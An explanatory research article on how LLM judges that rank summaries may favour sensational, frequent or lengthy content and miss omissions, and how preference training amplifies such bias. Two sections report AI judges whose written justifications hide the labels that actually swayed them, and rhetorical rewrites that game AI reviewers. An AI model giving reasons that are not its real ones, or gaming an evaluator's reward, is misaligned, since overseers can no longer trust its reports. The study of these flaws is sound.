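# LLM judges that rank summaries for training: bias toward prominent, frequent and sensational content

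## How an LLM's ranking of summaries becomes a training signal

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. People often use LLMs to summarise news articles, reports and forum posts. To improve a model at this task, developers need a way to tell better summaries from worse ones. Human readers can do this, but they are slow and expensive, so developers often prompt another language model, called an LLM judge, to score or rank the summaries instead. The developers then train the summariser on the judge's scores or rankings.

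A summariser trained this way learns the judge's biases along with its sound judgements. LLM judges may favour summaries built around prominent, frequently repeated or sensational content over summaries that state all the key facts. If so, training would teach summarisers to omit key facts. Researchers have studied parts of this claim, but nobody appears to have had an LLM judge choose between sensational and complete summaries and then trained a summariser on its choices. The claim therefore rests on partial evidence and on how training turns a judge's rankings into a summariser's behaviour.

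### The three parts of the claim

Suppose a news article reports that a factory fire killed three people (fact a), that a gas leak caused the fire (fact b) and that inspectors had warned the owner in March (fact c). All three are key facts. Here are four candidate summaries, meaning summaries of the same source that a judge is to rank:

| Summary | Text | Key facts stated |
|---|---|---|
| X | A gas leak caused a factory fire that killed three people. | a, b |
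| Y | A gas leak caused a factory fire that killed three people; inspectors had warned the owner in March. | a, b, c |
| W | A factory fire killed three people; inspectors had warned the owner in March. | a, c |
| Z | A terrifying gas leak unleashed a nightmare factory blaze that killed three people. | a, b |

Completeness is the share of the source's key facts that a summary states, so Y is fully complete and the other three reach two thirds. A judge that ranks X above Y tolerates an omission, which is a key fact that a summary leaves out. Suppose most of the summariser's candidates mention the gas leak and few mention the warning. Ranking X above W then points to a preference for frequent content, because both omit one fact but X keeps the common one. Ranking Z above X shows a preference for sensational wording, meaning emotional or exaggerated phrasing that adds no fact. A judge could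 have any one of these faults without the others.

A judge that favors length might pick Y over X because Y is seven words longer, and attach no value to the warning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found in *Direct Preference Optimization* that GPT-4 (the March 2023 version), given a simple prompt, preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. In the comparison of X and W, the cause of a fire may matter more than an earlier inspection. Salience, meaning how prominent or important information appears to a reader or model, often matches real importance, so a test of the effect of frequency has to establish separately that the rare fact was important enough to include.

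"Frequent" can mean four things. An article may repeat a detail, mentioning the leak in its headline, its opening and two quotations, but the warning only once. A detail may recur across sources, as when eight of ten newspapers report the leak and only two report the warning. It may appear in most of the candidate summaries, as the leak does in the example. Or it may be common in the genre, as reports of fires usually give a cause and seldom an inspection history. These tend to coincide, but if the prompt contains only the article and two summaries, the judge has no information about the other candidates, and only repetition in the article or the habits of the genre can influence it.

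Some ranking methods deliberately favor content that many candidates share. *BRIDO* (2025) ranks each candidate by its similarity to the others, aiming to reduce hallucination (statements the source does not support). *SCURank* (Wang, Lin and Kao, 2026) extracts short statements of a single fact, called content units, from the summaries and weights each one by its frequency across the candidates. Such rules would normally rank X above W.

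### From candidate summaries to labels

Rankings were used to train summarisers before LLMs did the judging. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) gathered summaries of Reddit posts written by several models and by the posts' authors, and paid labellers to pick the better of two. They used those choices to train a reward model, which gives a text a numerical score, and then tuned the summariser to earn high scores. Labellers rated the tuned models' summaries above the untuned models' on every quality they assessed, especially coverage of important information. But the tuned models also wrote longer summaries, and for the larger model length accounted for about a third of the gain in human preference.

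In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model replaces the labellers. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, used Google's PaLM 2 Large as the judge. They gave it a post and two candidate summaries and asked which summary was better. This is called direct ranking, because the judge orders whole summaries without first breaking them into facts. The researchers recorded the probabilities the judge gave to the answers "1" and "2", then swapped the summaries and asked again, because judges tend to favour a text for its place in the prompt (position bias). They used the average of the two runs as the label. If the judge gave X a probability of 0.58 against W in one order and 0.52 in the other, the label would be 0.55 for X and 0.45 for W.

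In statistical terms, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the probability that a model prefers one text replaces the probability that a person does, and bias in the model's preferences can distort the training objective. Human evaluators still preferred RLAIF summaries to those of a conventionally trained model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for summaries from a model trained on human labels. They were evenly split when they compared the RLAIF summaries directly with those from the model trained on human labels. The evaluators ranked overall quality, so these figures don't show how complete the summaries were.

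LLM judges and people often disagree about which summary is better. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models as judges on 1,000 Reddit comparisons with human labels. GPT-4 (June 2023 version) matched the human choice 72.9% of the time when it picked between two summaries and 76.1% when it gave scores instead. For Llama 3 70B, a 2024 Meta model, the figures were 58.1% and 73.7%. People also disagree with each other; the researchers working with Stiennon and colleagues agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons. An agreement rate cannot distinguish scattered disagreement, which mostly adds noise, from a systematic bias toward one kind of content.

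When a judge gives scores, developers still have to turn them into preference pairs, each made up of two candidate summaries of the same source, one labelled preferred and the other rejected. Song, Yun and colleagues (2024) did this on a large scale in *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*. They drew 14,000 texts from seven datasets, had 13 models summarise them, and kept 125,000 summaries for which Llama 3 judges, of 8 or 70 billion parameters, returned usable feedback. A preferred summary had to score at least 4 out of 5, or 80% if the judge gave percentages, and the rejected one had to score at least one point, or 20 percentage points, lower. They trained on 92,000 pairs for each version of the feedback.

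Such a threshold discards near-ties, so a slight bias enters the training data only when it pushes a score across the threshold. A method that uses the full ranking keeps every comparison. Four candidates yield six pairs, and the pair that the judge could barely separate counts as much as the others.

### Three uses of a ranking

Most training on preferences starts from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula of 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives each summary $y$ of a source $x$ a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and converts the difference between two rewards into a probability:

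$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\succ$ means "is preferred to" and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Two summaries with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. Solving the formula for the reward gap gives the log-odds of the preference, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the preference. The Plackett-Luce model extends this to whole rankings by treating each ranking as a series of choices: the best of all the candidates, then the best of those left, and so on.

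**A reward model with reinforcement learning.** Developers fit the reward model so that the formula reproduces the judge's labels. The summariser then writes summaries, receives their rewards, and shifts toward texts that earn more. A penalty restrains it:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

In this expression, $\pi$ is the summariser being trained, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model from which it started, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two differ. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalised. Lee and colleagues also tried a version without a reward model, in which the judge rated each new summary from 1 to 10 and the rescaled score was used as the reward. With the smallest PaLM 2 model as judge, evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to those of the conventionally trained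 model 74% of the time.

**Direct preference optimisation (DPO).** Rafailov and colleagues showed that developers can skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. The objective above has a known solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The term $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for $r$ expresses the reward through the summariser's own probabilities, and when that expression goes into the Bradley-Terry formula, $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can minimise on a fixed set of preference pairs, with $y_w$ the preferred summary and $y_l$ the rejected one:

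$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Each training step raises the probability of the preferred summary and lowers that of the rejected one, with a larger change where the model currently has the order wrong. The label covers the whole text. If the judge picks X over W, the pair doesn't record whether the warning, the missing cause or the phrasing made W lose, and the update makes all of W less likely.

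**Contrastive training.** Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *BRIO*, started from a weakness in ordinary training, which shows a model one reference summary per article and nothing about the relative merit of other attempts. BART, a widely used summariser, gave the higher probability to the better of two candidates only 54.8% of the time. The yardstick there was ROUGE, a count of the words and phrases that a summary shares with the reference. Their remedy was to generate varied candidates with the model, sort them from best ($S_1$) to worst, and add this loss:

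$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ctr}} = \sum_i \sum_{j>i} \max\big(0,\; f(S_j) - f(S_i) + (j-i)\lambda\big)$$

The function $f$ is the log-probability the summariser gives a candidate, adjusted for length. The loss is zero when $f$ is higher for every better-ranked candidate than for every worse-ranked one, by a margin that grows with the difference in rank. Liu and colleagues added this loss to the ordinary loss on the reference summary so that the model could still write summaries, and the share of candidate pairs it ordered correctly rose to 79.6%.

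They sorted the candidates by ROUGE, but the loss works with any ordering. Wang and colleagues describe how later researchers replaced ROUGE with an LLM's direct ranking, known as GPTRank. The margin depends only on rank, so a candidate placed one position above another gets the same margin whether the judge found it slightly better or much better.

### How a slight preference grows

Suppose X and W are equally good, and the reference model writes them equally often. The judge prefers X 55% of the time. The log-odds are $\ln(0.55/0.45) \approx 0.20$, which under Bradley-Terry is also the reward gap. Putting that gap into the solution for $\pi^*$ gives the odds after training:

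$$\frac{\pi^*(X)}{\pi^*(W)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(X)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(W)} \times \left(\frac{0.55}{0.45}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 10 and the odds grow by a factor of about 7.4, so an even split becomes roughly 88 to 12. If these were the only two possible summaries, the inspectors' warning would go from appearing in half of the summariser's output to appearing in about one summary in eight. The preference causing this drop is small enough that someone reading the judge's verdicts might mistake it for chance.

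Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, proved the equivalent result for a population of human raters. It holds for both DPO and reinforcement learning with a reward model, since they have the same optimum. They give the usual range of $\beta$ as 0.01 to 0.1. In their example, a preference of 80% to 20% becomes 99.9999% to 0.0001% at 0.1. The effect is weaker at higher $\beta$. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default but 0.5 for summarising Reddit posts, and at 0.5 the judge's 55% would yield only about 60 to 40.

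Contrastive training has no $\beta$, but it can also widen a narrow majority. Let $d$ be the lead of X over W in $f$, and suppose the summariser cannot predict which of the two the judge will put first. For two neighbouring candidates, the average loss is $0.55\max(0, \lambda - d) + 0.45\max(0, \lambda + d)$, which is smallest at $d = \lambda$. Any majority, whether 51% or 99%, leads to the same margin $\lambda$. In practice, the ordinary loss on the reference summary counteracts this effect.

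The figure of 88 to 12 assumes that the labels follow the judge's probabilities, either as soft labels of 0.55 and 0.45 or as repeated draws in which X wins 55% of the time. If a developer instead records only the more likely answer, X wins this pair every time, the log-odds have no upper limit, and the theoretical optimum gives W a probability of zero. The figure also assumes ample data and training that reaches the optimum.

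Real training often stops well before the theoretical optimum. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) points out that $\beta$ both sets the optimum and multiplies the DPO gradient. The small values that make the theoretical shift large therefore also shrink each update, and a run with a fixed number of steps may cover only part of the distance. Training can also move toward a different result. According to *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024), DPO can extrapolate wrongly to texts outside its dataset and even lower the probability of summaries that the labels preferred. X might become more likely relative to W while both become less likely relative to a third text that no judge ranked.

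Length is the nearest practical test of whether preference training magnifies a superficial trait, and the training does magnify it. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that DPO exploited length heavily across a range of settings on two standard datasets of human feedback. The algorithm may be part of the cause, as *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that DPO's optimisation is itself sensitive to length. That weakens the analogy with a preference for frequent facts, which would have to come through the labels.

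Amplification can be desirable. Slocum and colleagues note that when raters differ through random error, overweighting the majority reduces the noise, much as a vote would. If X really were slightly better than W, a developer would want the summariser to write X more than 55% of the time. The training objective treats a small true difference and a small bias identically, so developers need to find out which of the two a judge's preference reflects.

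## Experiments that change the wording and keep the facts

Researchers can test for a preference like Z (the sensational summary of the factory fire) over X (the plain one) by rewording a text without changing its facts and running the judge again. Most of these experiments use answers to questions, short stories or scientific papers. The one closest to news summaries uses headlines.

### Five headlines for the same event

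In *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) first measured how common sensational headlines are. They collected 63,926 headlines that three Chinese outlets published between January and September 2026 and graded each on a five-level scale that starts at objective description. The top two levels cover suspense, threat and manipulation on several dimensions at once. Headlines at these levels made up 6.8% of the total at the state news agency Xinhua, 10.1% at China News Service and 17.2% at Jingchu Net. Health news had the highest share, at 25.2%. The most common device was a shocking number, which appeared in 20.7% of all headlines.

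For their experiment, Zhou and Zhang took 30 real and 30 invented events and wrote five headlines for each:

- an objective baseline;
- a version with a negative verb;
- a version with emotional wording and an approximate number;
- a version with a positive slant;
- a passive restatement.

The study also included 29 naturally occurring pairs, each with one objective and one manipulative headline. Four Chinese models from 2026 rated how misleading each headline was and how severe the event was, both on five-point scales. Each model answered every question five times, at a setting that allows slight random variation. The main experiment yielded 16,591 valid calls.

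All five versions describe the same event, so a judge that rated only the facts would give them the same severity, but none of the four models did. Emotional wording with an approximate number raised the severity rating by 0.65 to 0.88 points, and the positive slant lowered it by 0.34 to 0.52.

| Model | Severity: emotional wording and approximate number | Severity: positive slant | Misleadingness: negative verb | Cut in severity bias when the model also saw the article |
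|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | +0.65 | −0.47 | +1.06 | 75% |
| Dots3-note-preview | +0.88 | −0.52 | +0.85 | 80% |
| LongCat-2.0 | +0.71 | −0.34 | +0.33 | 64% |
| MiMo-v2.5-pro | +0.76 | −0.47 | +0.70 | 54% |

The first three columns of figures show differences from the objective baseline, in points. Rewriting alone cannot explain the severity results, since ratings rose with alarming wording and fell with reassuring wording. Real and invented events gave similar results. In the natural pairs, the manipulative headline also raised severity ratings, but by a smaller amount, 0.19 to 0.54 points.

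Inferring severity from tone is a reasonable guess when a model sees only a headline, because editors tend to save their strongest words for serious news. Recall of the events would have helped little. In a separate test of six models, awareness of the underlying facts ranged from 7.3% to 24.7%, and no model showed any awareness of 11 of the 30 real events.

Zhou and Zhang also gave the models the article body, so they no longer had to guess severity from the headline alone. The severity bias fell by 54 to 80%, but some remained in every model. If those percentages apply to the emotional headlines in the table, the remaining bias was between about 0.16 points (DeepSeek) and 0.35 points (MiMo). This condition is more relevant to training summarisers, because a judge that ranks summaries usually has the source in its prompt, as in the set-up of Lee and colleagues. Training can magnify a small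 preference, but nobody has measured how a bias of a third of a point in severity affects which of two summaries a judge prefers.

### More severe, but also more misleading

The same models also rated the loaded headlines as more misleading. A negative verb raised the misleadingness rating by 0.33 to 1.06 points, and emotional wording with an approximate number had about the same effect. The positive slant raised it less, and the passive restatement had the lowest rating of all. In the natural pairs, all four models rated the manipulative headline as more misleading, by 0.59 to 1.32 points.

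Whether an LLM judge favours sensational content may depend on the question it is given. A judge asked which summary conveys the most important news might rank summary Z higher because its wording makes the fire sound worse, while a judge asked which summary is more accurate might rank it lower because of the same wording. Developers who use direct ranking usually ask only which summary is better, which leaves the judge to weigh importance against accuracy.

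A simple model shows how much depends on those weights. Suppose a judge's overall score rises by $w$ for each point of severity and falls by $v$ for each point of misleadingness. Sensational wording then changes the score by

$$\Delta = w\,\Delta S - v\,\Delta M,$$

where $\Delta S$ and $\Delta M$ are the changes in the two ratings. The judge favours the sensational version only if $w/v$ exceeds $\Delta M/\Delta S$. In the natural pairs that ratio is about 1.4 for Dots, 1.5 for MiMo, 3 for LongCat and 7 for DeepSeek, so a judge with equal weights would reject the manipulative headline in every case. The rewritten headlines give a less clear answer. If emotional wording raised misleadingness by exactly as much as the negative verb did, the ratio would be about 1.6 for DeepSeek, close to 1 for Dots and MiMo, and below 0.5 for LongCat, which would then prefer the emotional headline at equal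 weights. The calculation assumes that a point on one scale is worth a point on the other, and real judges may not add up their criteria in this way at all.

The models rated the severity of one headline at a time, so their ratings don't measure preferences between summaries. A model could rate the fire as more severe after reading Z and still pick X as the better summary. The results apply more closely to tasks where a model selects the most important items from many, as in audits of social media ranking.

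The experiment has other limits, most of which Zhou and Zhang acknowledge. Several variants change more than one feature at once. For example, the emotional headline also replaces an exact figure with an approximate one, so part of its effect may come from the number. If "47 injured" becomes "nearly 50 injured", the headline describes a slightly worse event, so a higher rating is partly correct. Only the emotional phrasing is strictly sensational wording.

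There is also less evidence than the number of calls suggests. Five answers to the same question about the same headline are nearly identical, and all four models read the same headlines, so an oddity in one rewrite affects twenty ratings on each scale. The real sample is 60 events and 29 pairs. Zhou and Zhang report average differences without confidence intervals or event-level random effects, which would account for the similarity between ratings of the same event. They warn that a reanalysis could widen or narrow the differences between models. The same caution applies to the significance levels they give for the effect of the article (p < .01 for each model).

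The study's comparison with people is small and covers only part of the experiment. Twenty participants each rated 30 headlines, giving each headline ten ratings. They rated the negative-verb headlines 0.76 points more misleading than the baselines, within the models' range of 0.33 to 1.06. The comparison did not measure how much emotional wording would raise people's severity ratings, so the study cannot show whether the models are more easily swayed than human readers. The study also covers only Chinese news and a single set of models.

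### Judges that penalise emotional answers

In an older experiment, LLM judges chose between two answers, and an emotional tone counted against the answer that had it. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced CALM, a framework that tests LLM judges for twelve kinds of bias. Its test of emotional tone used 500 questions from sets of mathematics and science problems. GPT-4 Turbo wrote two answers to each question. Both had to be correct, complete and about equally long, but one was less clear and coherent. GPT-4 Turbo then rewrote one of them in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, and six judges from 2024 compared the pair again.

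The measure was the share of verdicts that stayed the same after the rewrite. The result depended heavily on which answer received the emotion:

| Judge | Angry tone in the better answer | Angry tone in the worse answer | Cheerful tone in the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 64% | 95% | 80% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 37% | 92% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 24% | 99% | 73% |
| GLM-4 | 38% | 95% | 77% |
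| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26% | 97% | 61% |
| Qwen2-72B | 28% | 93% | 73% |

Adding emotion to the worse answer rarely made it win, so the judges did not seem to favor emotion. But adding anger to the better answer made GPT-4o change its verdict about three times in four. Chance explains little of this, because the judges repeated at least 97% of their verdicts when nothing had changed. Sadness and fear had effects similar to anger's, and cheerfulness had a smaller effect. Ye and colleagues also report a single average for each judge (0.70 for GPT-4o), which hides the direction of the bias because it combines the results for better and worse answers.

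A summariser trained on judgements like these would learn to avoid emotional wording, though models newer than these six may judge differently.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, criticise CALM's measure because it only checks whether a judge agrees with itself. It therefore counts a verdict that changes from wrong to right as a failure and one that stays wrong as a success. Their benchmark counts only cases the judge got right before the rewrite, and they use a strong model to remove rewrites that changed which answer was really better. The criticism casts doubt on the size of CALM's figures more than their direction, because error alone would not produce such a gap between the results when emotion is added to the better answer and when it is added to the worse one.

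A more serious difficulty is that an angry answer to a science question differs from a sensational news summary. In one CALM example, the question is about dictionary order. The angry version tells the reader that it is not rocket science and ends by ordering them to get it right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had preferred this answer before the anger was added. It called the angry version more direct and technically precise, but criticized its confrontational tone and chose the other answer. Many people would do the same. The writer's anger is aimed at the reader, whereas "nightmare factory blaze" in summary Z describes the event. Dramatic language is also more common in reports of fires than in explanations of alphabetical order, so a judge may find it less out of place in a news summary.

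There appears to be no published test that compares sensational and neutral summaries of the same article. Such a test would need pairs like X and Z, matched for length and shown in both orders with the article in the prompt. It would also need to ask the judge both "which is more important?" and "which is more accurate?", because the headline ratings suggest that these questions could produce opposite rankings. Adding Y, the complete summary, would show whether dramatic wording can outweigh a missing fact.

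### Emphasis and confidence

Wording can also make a fact more prominent without adding emotion. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 120 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote each paper in both directions along six dimensions, with instructions to preserve its findings. Five models from 2025 and 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, then reviewed the rewrites.

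The reviewers responded more to what a paper stressed and how firmly it made its claims than to the complexity of its prose. Placing more emphasis on the evidence already in a paper raised its overall score by an average of 0.29 points, and placing less emphasis on it lowered the score by 0.30. Making the claims more assertive raised the score by 0.19, and making them more cautious lowered it by 0.35. Drawing attention to the paper's contributions added 0.19, compared with 0.05 for weaving them into the narrative. More sophisticated vocabulary and syntax made almost no difference.

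This gives limited support to the part of the claim about prominent content. Li and colleagues checked automatically that citations, code and similar elements survived the rewriting, but they did not require each sentence to keep its exact meaning, so some rewrites may have changed more than emphasis. The effects varied widely with the models and the instructions. Greater emphasis on evidence added an average of 0.56 points when Opus 4.8 rewrote the papers and the reviewers had strict instructions, but only 0.08 when GPT-5.5 rewrote them and the reviewers had standard instructions. Low initial scores tended to rise after rewriting and high ones tended to fall, which would happen with noisy scores even if rewriting had no effect. Li and colleagues largely avoided this problem by comparing the two directions of each rewrite. However, their reviewers scored papers separately and never ranked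 two versions against each other.

Elaborate writing can also mislead a judge in a direct comparison. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) reports that GPT-5.6, used without extended reasoning, lost 11.3 percentage points of accuracy on one benchmark when the worse answer was the more elaborate one. Adjectives such as "terrifying" make a summary longer as well as more dramatic, so researchers who don't match summaries for length could confuse a preference for drama with a preference for length.

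### Labels that justifications leave out

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested whether the reasons a judge gives for its verdicts can be trusted, since developers might read them to catch such biases. The researchers gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories, and asked for a choice and a brief reason. After each pair, they added an invented sentence about each text, for example that a human expert wrote it or that it dated from 1950. They then swapped the sentences between the two texts and asked again.

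The labels affected the judges' verdicts. GPT-4o chose the first answer in 72 of 100 pairs when that answer was labelled 2025 and the other 1950, but in only 42 when the labels were swapped. For Gemini the figures were 58 and 42. Both models favoured texts labelled as written by a human, followed by those labelled as written by a language model and then those labelled as of unknown origin. Gemini chose the first story 83 times when the label credited it to a human and the other to a language model, and 61 times when the labels were swapped. The judges' justifications never mentioned the labels and instead cited qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness, so a judge that praises a summary's completeness may have chosen it for another reason.

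Some of the smaller shifts, of three or four pairs in a hundred, could be chance. The labels may also have changed more verdicts than the published figures show, because these are net differences, in which flips in opposite directions cancel out. Some of the labels are relevant, since an answer from 1950 to a scientific question may well be out of date. This applies less to short stories, where the label still moved GPT-4o's choices by 16 points.

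Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) found in *Faithful or Fabricated?* that labels stating who wrote a summary shifted both a judge's verdicts and its explanations, and that having the judge record its evidence before choosing reduced the problem. Developers can leave such labels out of a prompt, but the judge still has to read the wording of the summaries it compares. The label experiments are therefore less useful for predicting which summaries a judge will favour than for assessing whether its explanations would reveal the reason.

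The evidence is mixed on whether judges mention the cues that sway them. In CALM's dictionary example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the angry tone as a reason for its choice. A larger follow-up to the label experiment, *The Judge Who Never Admits* by Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), tested six models released between 2024 and 2025. Most still almost never mentioned the labels, but two often did when judging answers to factual questions. Gemma 3 27B mentioned the date labels in 46% of its justifications and Qwen3 235B in 57%, and their verdicts still shifted by 37 and 32 points. When the same two models judged stories, they mentioned the dates in 0% and 5% of justifications, although the dates still shifted their choices by about 30 points. By contrast, Qwen3 mentioned labels for the author's ethnicity in 46% of its justifications of factual answers, but its choices shifted by only 3 points.

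## Tests of whether judges notice missing content

A judge's explanations don't reliably show whether it noticed a missing fact, but researchers can test this more directly in two ways. Both address one part of the claim, that judges tolerate omissions.

In a deletion test, researchers remove a fact from a complete summary and ask the judge to score both versions. In the factory-fire example, Y is the complete summary and X is the same summary without the inspectors' warning. Since the rest of the text stays the same, a lower score for X must come from the deletion. But because the two versions are nearly identical, the test shows little about how a judge would weigh a missing fact against better writing or fewer errors.

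Researchers can also compare a judge's completeness scores with human annotators' scores on summaries that differ naturally. This shows whether the judge ranks realistic summaries as people do, but not why, because more complete summaries may also be longer or better written. Annotators can overlook omissions too.

### Deleting facts from clinical notes

The most detailed deletion test uses clinical notes that summarize conversations between a doctor and a patient. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) started with public collections of clinician-written notes. All 98 notes they audited differed from the transcript in at least one material way, so they had a model list the facts that each transcript establishes and repaired the notes to match. They then made 293 pairs in which one version lacks a fact and 202 in which one version has an added or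 altered statement.

The judge, a GPT-family model without extended reasoning, read the transcript with one note at a time. Fox and colleagues varied whether they asked it about faithfulness alone or also about missing information, whether it gave a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and whether they asked once or eight times. The table gives the share of pairs in which the flawed note scored below its clean version, with ties counted as half. Random guessing would score 0.50.

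| The judge checks | Answer | Times asked | Added or altered content | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 |
| Faithfulness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 |
| Faithfulness | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 |
| Faithfulness | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 |
| Faithfulness and completeness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 |
| Faithfulness and completeness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 |
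| Faithfulness and completeness | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 |
| Faithfulness and completeness | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 |

A judge that checks only faithfulness isn't asked to penalize omissions, so the results in the first four rows are unsurprising. The last four are more telling because those judges were asked whether anything important was missing. Even the best of these designs scored the incomplete note lower in only 63% of pairs, compared with 94% for notes with added or altered content. These figures measure how often each kind of flaw lowers the score, but the study doesn't report by how much.

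The judge overlooked critical facts as well as trivial ones. With the best design, it scored 0.683 when the removed fact was graded critical, not much higher than the 0.568 for peripheral facts. The edits explain part of this weakness. In 57 of the 293 pairs, the note still stated the removed fact somewhere else, and the judge did no better than chance on these pairs (0.526). A judge that ignores such an edit may be right, because the note still contains the fact. When the fact was gone entirely, the judge scored 0.690.

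Other prompts produced the same gap. A judge that scored several named dimensions one by one reached 0.568 on omissions and 0.890 on added or altered content. Fox and colleagues also tested a faithfulness judge from their production system, whose prompt stated that omissions were not errors. Removing that line didn't help (0.518 before, 0.505 after), while adding an instruction to report omissions raised the result to 0.556. The one exception was a judge that first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each in the note.

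A Gemini-family model given two of the eight prompts scored 0.551 and 0.683 on omissions and above 0.95 on added or altered content. This model could not run without reasoning, so the comparison changes both the model and the amount of reasoning. More reasoning may help, since the omission score for one prompt, in which the judge had to list facts before checking them, rose from 0.546 to 0.669 when the model had room to reason. The table therefore probably understates what a reasoning judge can do.

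The comparison between the two kinds of flaw is weakened because the pairs with added or altered content all come from an earlier version of the benchmark. When Fox and colleagues kept only the omission pairs built by a uniform method, the gap for the best design widened slightly, from 0.305 to 0.329. They have no human baseline of their own, but they cite a study of AI-drafted messages to patients in which doctors caught roughly a quarter to a third of both omissions and factual errors. People may therefore be no better at spotting errors than omissions, but that study used a different task.

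### What ties mean for training

Most of the judge's failures on omissions were ties. When it scored each note once for faithfulness and completeness, it gave both versions the same score in 63% of pairs. It scored the incomplete note lower in 27%, which leaves about 10% in which it scored the incomplete note higher.

The effect on training depends on how developers turn scores into preference pairs. Under a threshold like the one Song and colleagues used, ties would drop out and the summariser would learn nothing from them. Direct ranking usually forces a choice, so some other difference between the summaries has to decide it. A slight bias toward length or dramatic wording would have the most influence in these cases.

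A weak preference for completeness could also be enough. The judge favoured the complete note 58.5% of the time, counting ties as half. If that figure held for every pair, the formula that turned a 55% preference into odds of 88 to 12 would turn this one into about 97 to 3, again at $\beta = 0.1$. The calculation assumes that nothing else about the summaries sways the judge, but candidate summaries usually differ in several ways, and a stronger preference for another feature could cancel or reverse the effect.

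### Meeting summaries, hospital records and edited documents

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) ran a smaller deletion test on meeting summaries in *COVERAGE-TRACE*. They built 80 pairs of summaries from the QMSum dataset. In each pair, one version states a target fact, such as a reason for a decision, a qualification or a quantity, and the other omits it. For one of several baselines, they gave Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from 2024, the source and one summary, asked it eight times whether anything was missing, and used the share of "yes" answers as the score.

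With Qwen, a randomly chosen incomplete summary had a 0.552 probability of getting a higher omission score than a randomly chosen complete one, where 0.5 is chance. The closest design in the clinical study, which also counted eight yes-or-no answers, reached 0.562 on the same measure. Both results were only slightly above chance, although the models and kinds of text differed.

The meeting test may be unusually hard, though. A classifier scored just 0.640 even though it was given the target fact and only had to decide whether the summary implied it. This suggests that some of the deletions were subtle or that the wording of the target facts made them hard to match. The study also has no pairs with factual errors, so it cannot show whether Qwen would have caught those more easily.

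Karkehabadi and colleagues' own method avoids asking the model for a verdict. They replace the target fact in the source $X$ with a plausible alternative, for instance "two thirds" for "three quarters", and measure how the model's average log-probability $\ell$ for the summary $S$ changes:

$$\Delta = \ell(S \mid X) - \ell(S \mid X_{\mathrm{altered}})$$

When the fact is replaced, the probability of a summary that states it should fall sharply, while the probability of one that omits it should hardly change. Averaged over several replacements, this test separated the two versions with a score of 0.814, compared with 0.552 when the same Qwen model was asked. Much of the difference may come from matching words. With a single replacement the score was 0.764, and it fell to 0.624 after the researchers subtracted the effect of rewordings that kept the meaning. Someone must also choose the fact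 to test in advance, whereas a judge has to identify which facts matter without being told.

In *OmitEHR*, Lin and Welch (2026) looked for omissions that arose naturally in LLM summaries of hospital records. They trained a detector on summaries that clinicians had written in the past, so that it learned which sentences of a patient's record clinicians tend to include. It then flagged important sentences that an LLM's summary had left out. Two clinicians reviewed the results for 25 admissions without knowing which system had produced them. The clinicians confirmed an average of 5.6 meaningful omissions per summary from the detector and 3.3 from a pipeline built entirely on LLMs. The pipeline found some omissions but missed many that the detector caught. These counts aren't detection rates, because nobody counted every omission in the summaries.

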